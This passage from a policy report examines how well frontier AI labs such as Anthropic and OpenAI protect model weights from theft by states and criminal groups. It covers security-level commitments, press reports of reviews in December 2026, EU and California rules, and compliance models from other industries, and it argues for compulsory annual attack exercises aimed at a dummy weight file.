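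The company is well placed to say this about itself, and it has little reason to exaggerate its own weakness. It knows much less about its competitors' systems, so its claim about them is an informed guess. The exclusions also cover more than exotic hacking, because a state could recruit one of the excluded insiders instead of using a zero-day.

These limits apply to Anthropic, whose strongest model is not on sale. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic uses this model, which it calls Model 2, heavily for coding and generating data, and has no plans to release it. A state that wanted it would therefore have to steal the weights or break into Anthropic's internal systems. Thezvi notes that Anthropic's weight security is still at ASL-3, a standard that does not cover such attackers. Anthropic might guard Model 2 more strictly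 than the standard requires, but outsiders cannot check.

For later models, Anthropic's policy separates what the company will do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In Anthropic's view, once AI can automate the work of large research teams, developers should make a strong argument that even groups backed by the leading states could not cause a catastrophe with stolen weights. Anthropic recommends SL4 for this, which looks too low because RAND designed only SL5 to stop a top-priority state operation.

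Anthropic does not promise to reach SL4 regardless of what others do. It argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. It does promise to delay development if it has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It makes a similar promise if it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors have contained the risk. Neither promise would apply in a close race with some careless competitors.

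OpenAI's public position is harder to compare. Blockport's summary of OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework lists measures such as encryption and approval by more than one person, but gangs and states can fare very differently against them. A lab that wants outsiders to judge its security should name the attackers it expects to stop, as Anthropic does.

### The reviews of December 2026

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to hackers working for China and other states. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that two people familiar with the matter said both companies were at or just below SL3. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both below SL3. Both articles retell the Financial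 Times story, so they aren't separate evidence.

The finding about states agrees with what Anthropic had said about itself in August. The words "just below" are more worrying, because a company below SL3 might lose its weights to criminal gangs. Anthropic says it can stop such gangs.

Anthropic replied that RAND had no access to its internal systems. If the raters lacked that access, they could not have tried to break in or counted the accounts that can read the weights, and they might have rated the company too low or too high. But the reply is not evidence that the rating is wrong. The reviewers' methods are not public and the sources are anonymous, so the rating deserves about as much weight as a well-informed opinion. Anthropic could best answer the rating by giving qualified testers access to its systems and publishing a summary of their findings.

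Experts including Brianna Rosen and Anne Neuberger commented on the reviews. Mehta sums up their advice as stronger safeguards, more government oversight and more investment. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) adds that better security could be very costly for the companies.

### What the law asks for

Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to set a security goal, which specifies the attackers their defences should stop. The goal has to cover insiders, as well as outsiders who don't work for a state, and each company decides which other attackers to expect. The code also covers protecting unreleased weights and testing that protection. Signing is voluntary, but it helps companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable models.

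METR (2025) has published a sample of the framework such a company might write, based mainly on the code's safety and security chapter. Some sections are placeholders for the developer to complete, so the developer chooses much of what a regulator will later hold it to.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework. It must describe how they secure unreleased weights against theft and tampering by insiders or outsiders, and how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. The law does not set a security level or require a simulated attack. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury. The law would not require them to report that a spy service had copied a model and used it for research.

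Bills on frontier AI are pending in the US Congress, but none has become law.

### Compliance models from other industries

Mitch and colleagues propose three ways to enforce security standards on AI developers and a fourth that relies on cooperation. The table gives their ratings.

| Approach | Who would run it | How it would check | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
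|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards | A new institute in the Commerce Department | Inspections and government break-in tests | High | High | High |
| Approval for federal use | The government's existing programme for approving cloud services, extended to AI | Outside audits and regular scans | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | A consortium of AI developers | Outside audits and regular scans | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
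| Voluntary cooperation | Companies and federal agencies together | No common check | Low | Low | Low |

Only the first approach would make government break-in tests compulsory, and only it would require developers to defend against states. It would apply to developers whose models exceed a threshold of training compute. A developer that broke the rules would first get a plan for fixing the problem, then face rising fines, and could eventually have to suspend operations. The second approach would apply only to companies that want to sell to the government. An industry consortium would know the labs' work best, but might keep its standards low so that developers would join. Voluntary cooperation could allow government testers to try to break into more labs, but it would not require any lab to take part.

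An electricity industry group ran voluntary standards for years, but some companies did not fully follow them. The group itself asked for legal powers, and Congress made the standards enforceable in 2005 after a series of blackouts. A later review found that the industry's cybersecurity standards still left out some recognised good practice.

Government programmes have also had problems. The Department of Homeland Security did not update the cybersecurity guidance in its chemical plant programme for more than a decade, and its authority to enforce the programme lapsed in 2023. The programme for approving cloud services was so slow that some agencies used unapproved ones. The health department's investigative staff shrank by 30% between 2010 and 2023, while complaints and incidents rose.

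### Whether to make testing compulsory

The main argument for compulsion is that labs bear only part of the harm from a theft, and competition discourages them from spending enough to prevent it. Nevo makes the same argument for government help. A common rule would put a lab's competitors under the same burden. Anthropic accepts part of the argument for compulsion, and writes in its policy that third parties should probably decide whether every relevant developer's case for safety is good enough. It published its own proposals for legal obligations on frontier developers in June 2026.

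Opponents can reply that labs already have strong reasons to guard their most valuable property, and that several have published security commitments without a law requiring them to. Mitch and colleagues also warn that strict rules could shut out smaller companies and help foreign competitors that don't face them. Limiting the rules to developers of the most dangerous models would address much of the concern about smaller companies. The concern about foreign competitors is more serious, although the theft of a lab's weights can help them too.

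It is also uncertain how well compulsion works. Mitch and colleagues could not determine which of the systems they studied produced the best security, because companies publish so little about their performance. Their ratings are judgements drawn from case studies and 17 interviews, few of them with current employees of AI labs. A regulator would also collect detailed accounts of every lab's weaknesses, which foreign intelligence services would want to obtain.

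These objections are stronger against a fixed list of controls than against compulsory testing. A list can be out of date before the regulator finishes writing it, while testers can change their methods every month. There are few frontier developers, so a regulator would not have the US health department's problem of overseeing more than a million organisations. A sensible first step would be to require each developer to undergo a long attack exercise every year, with government testers involved and a dummy weight file as the target. The developer could keep the technical findings secret but publish whether the testers copied the file, what help they started with, and how long the developer took to notice the attack.
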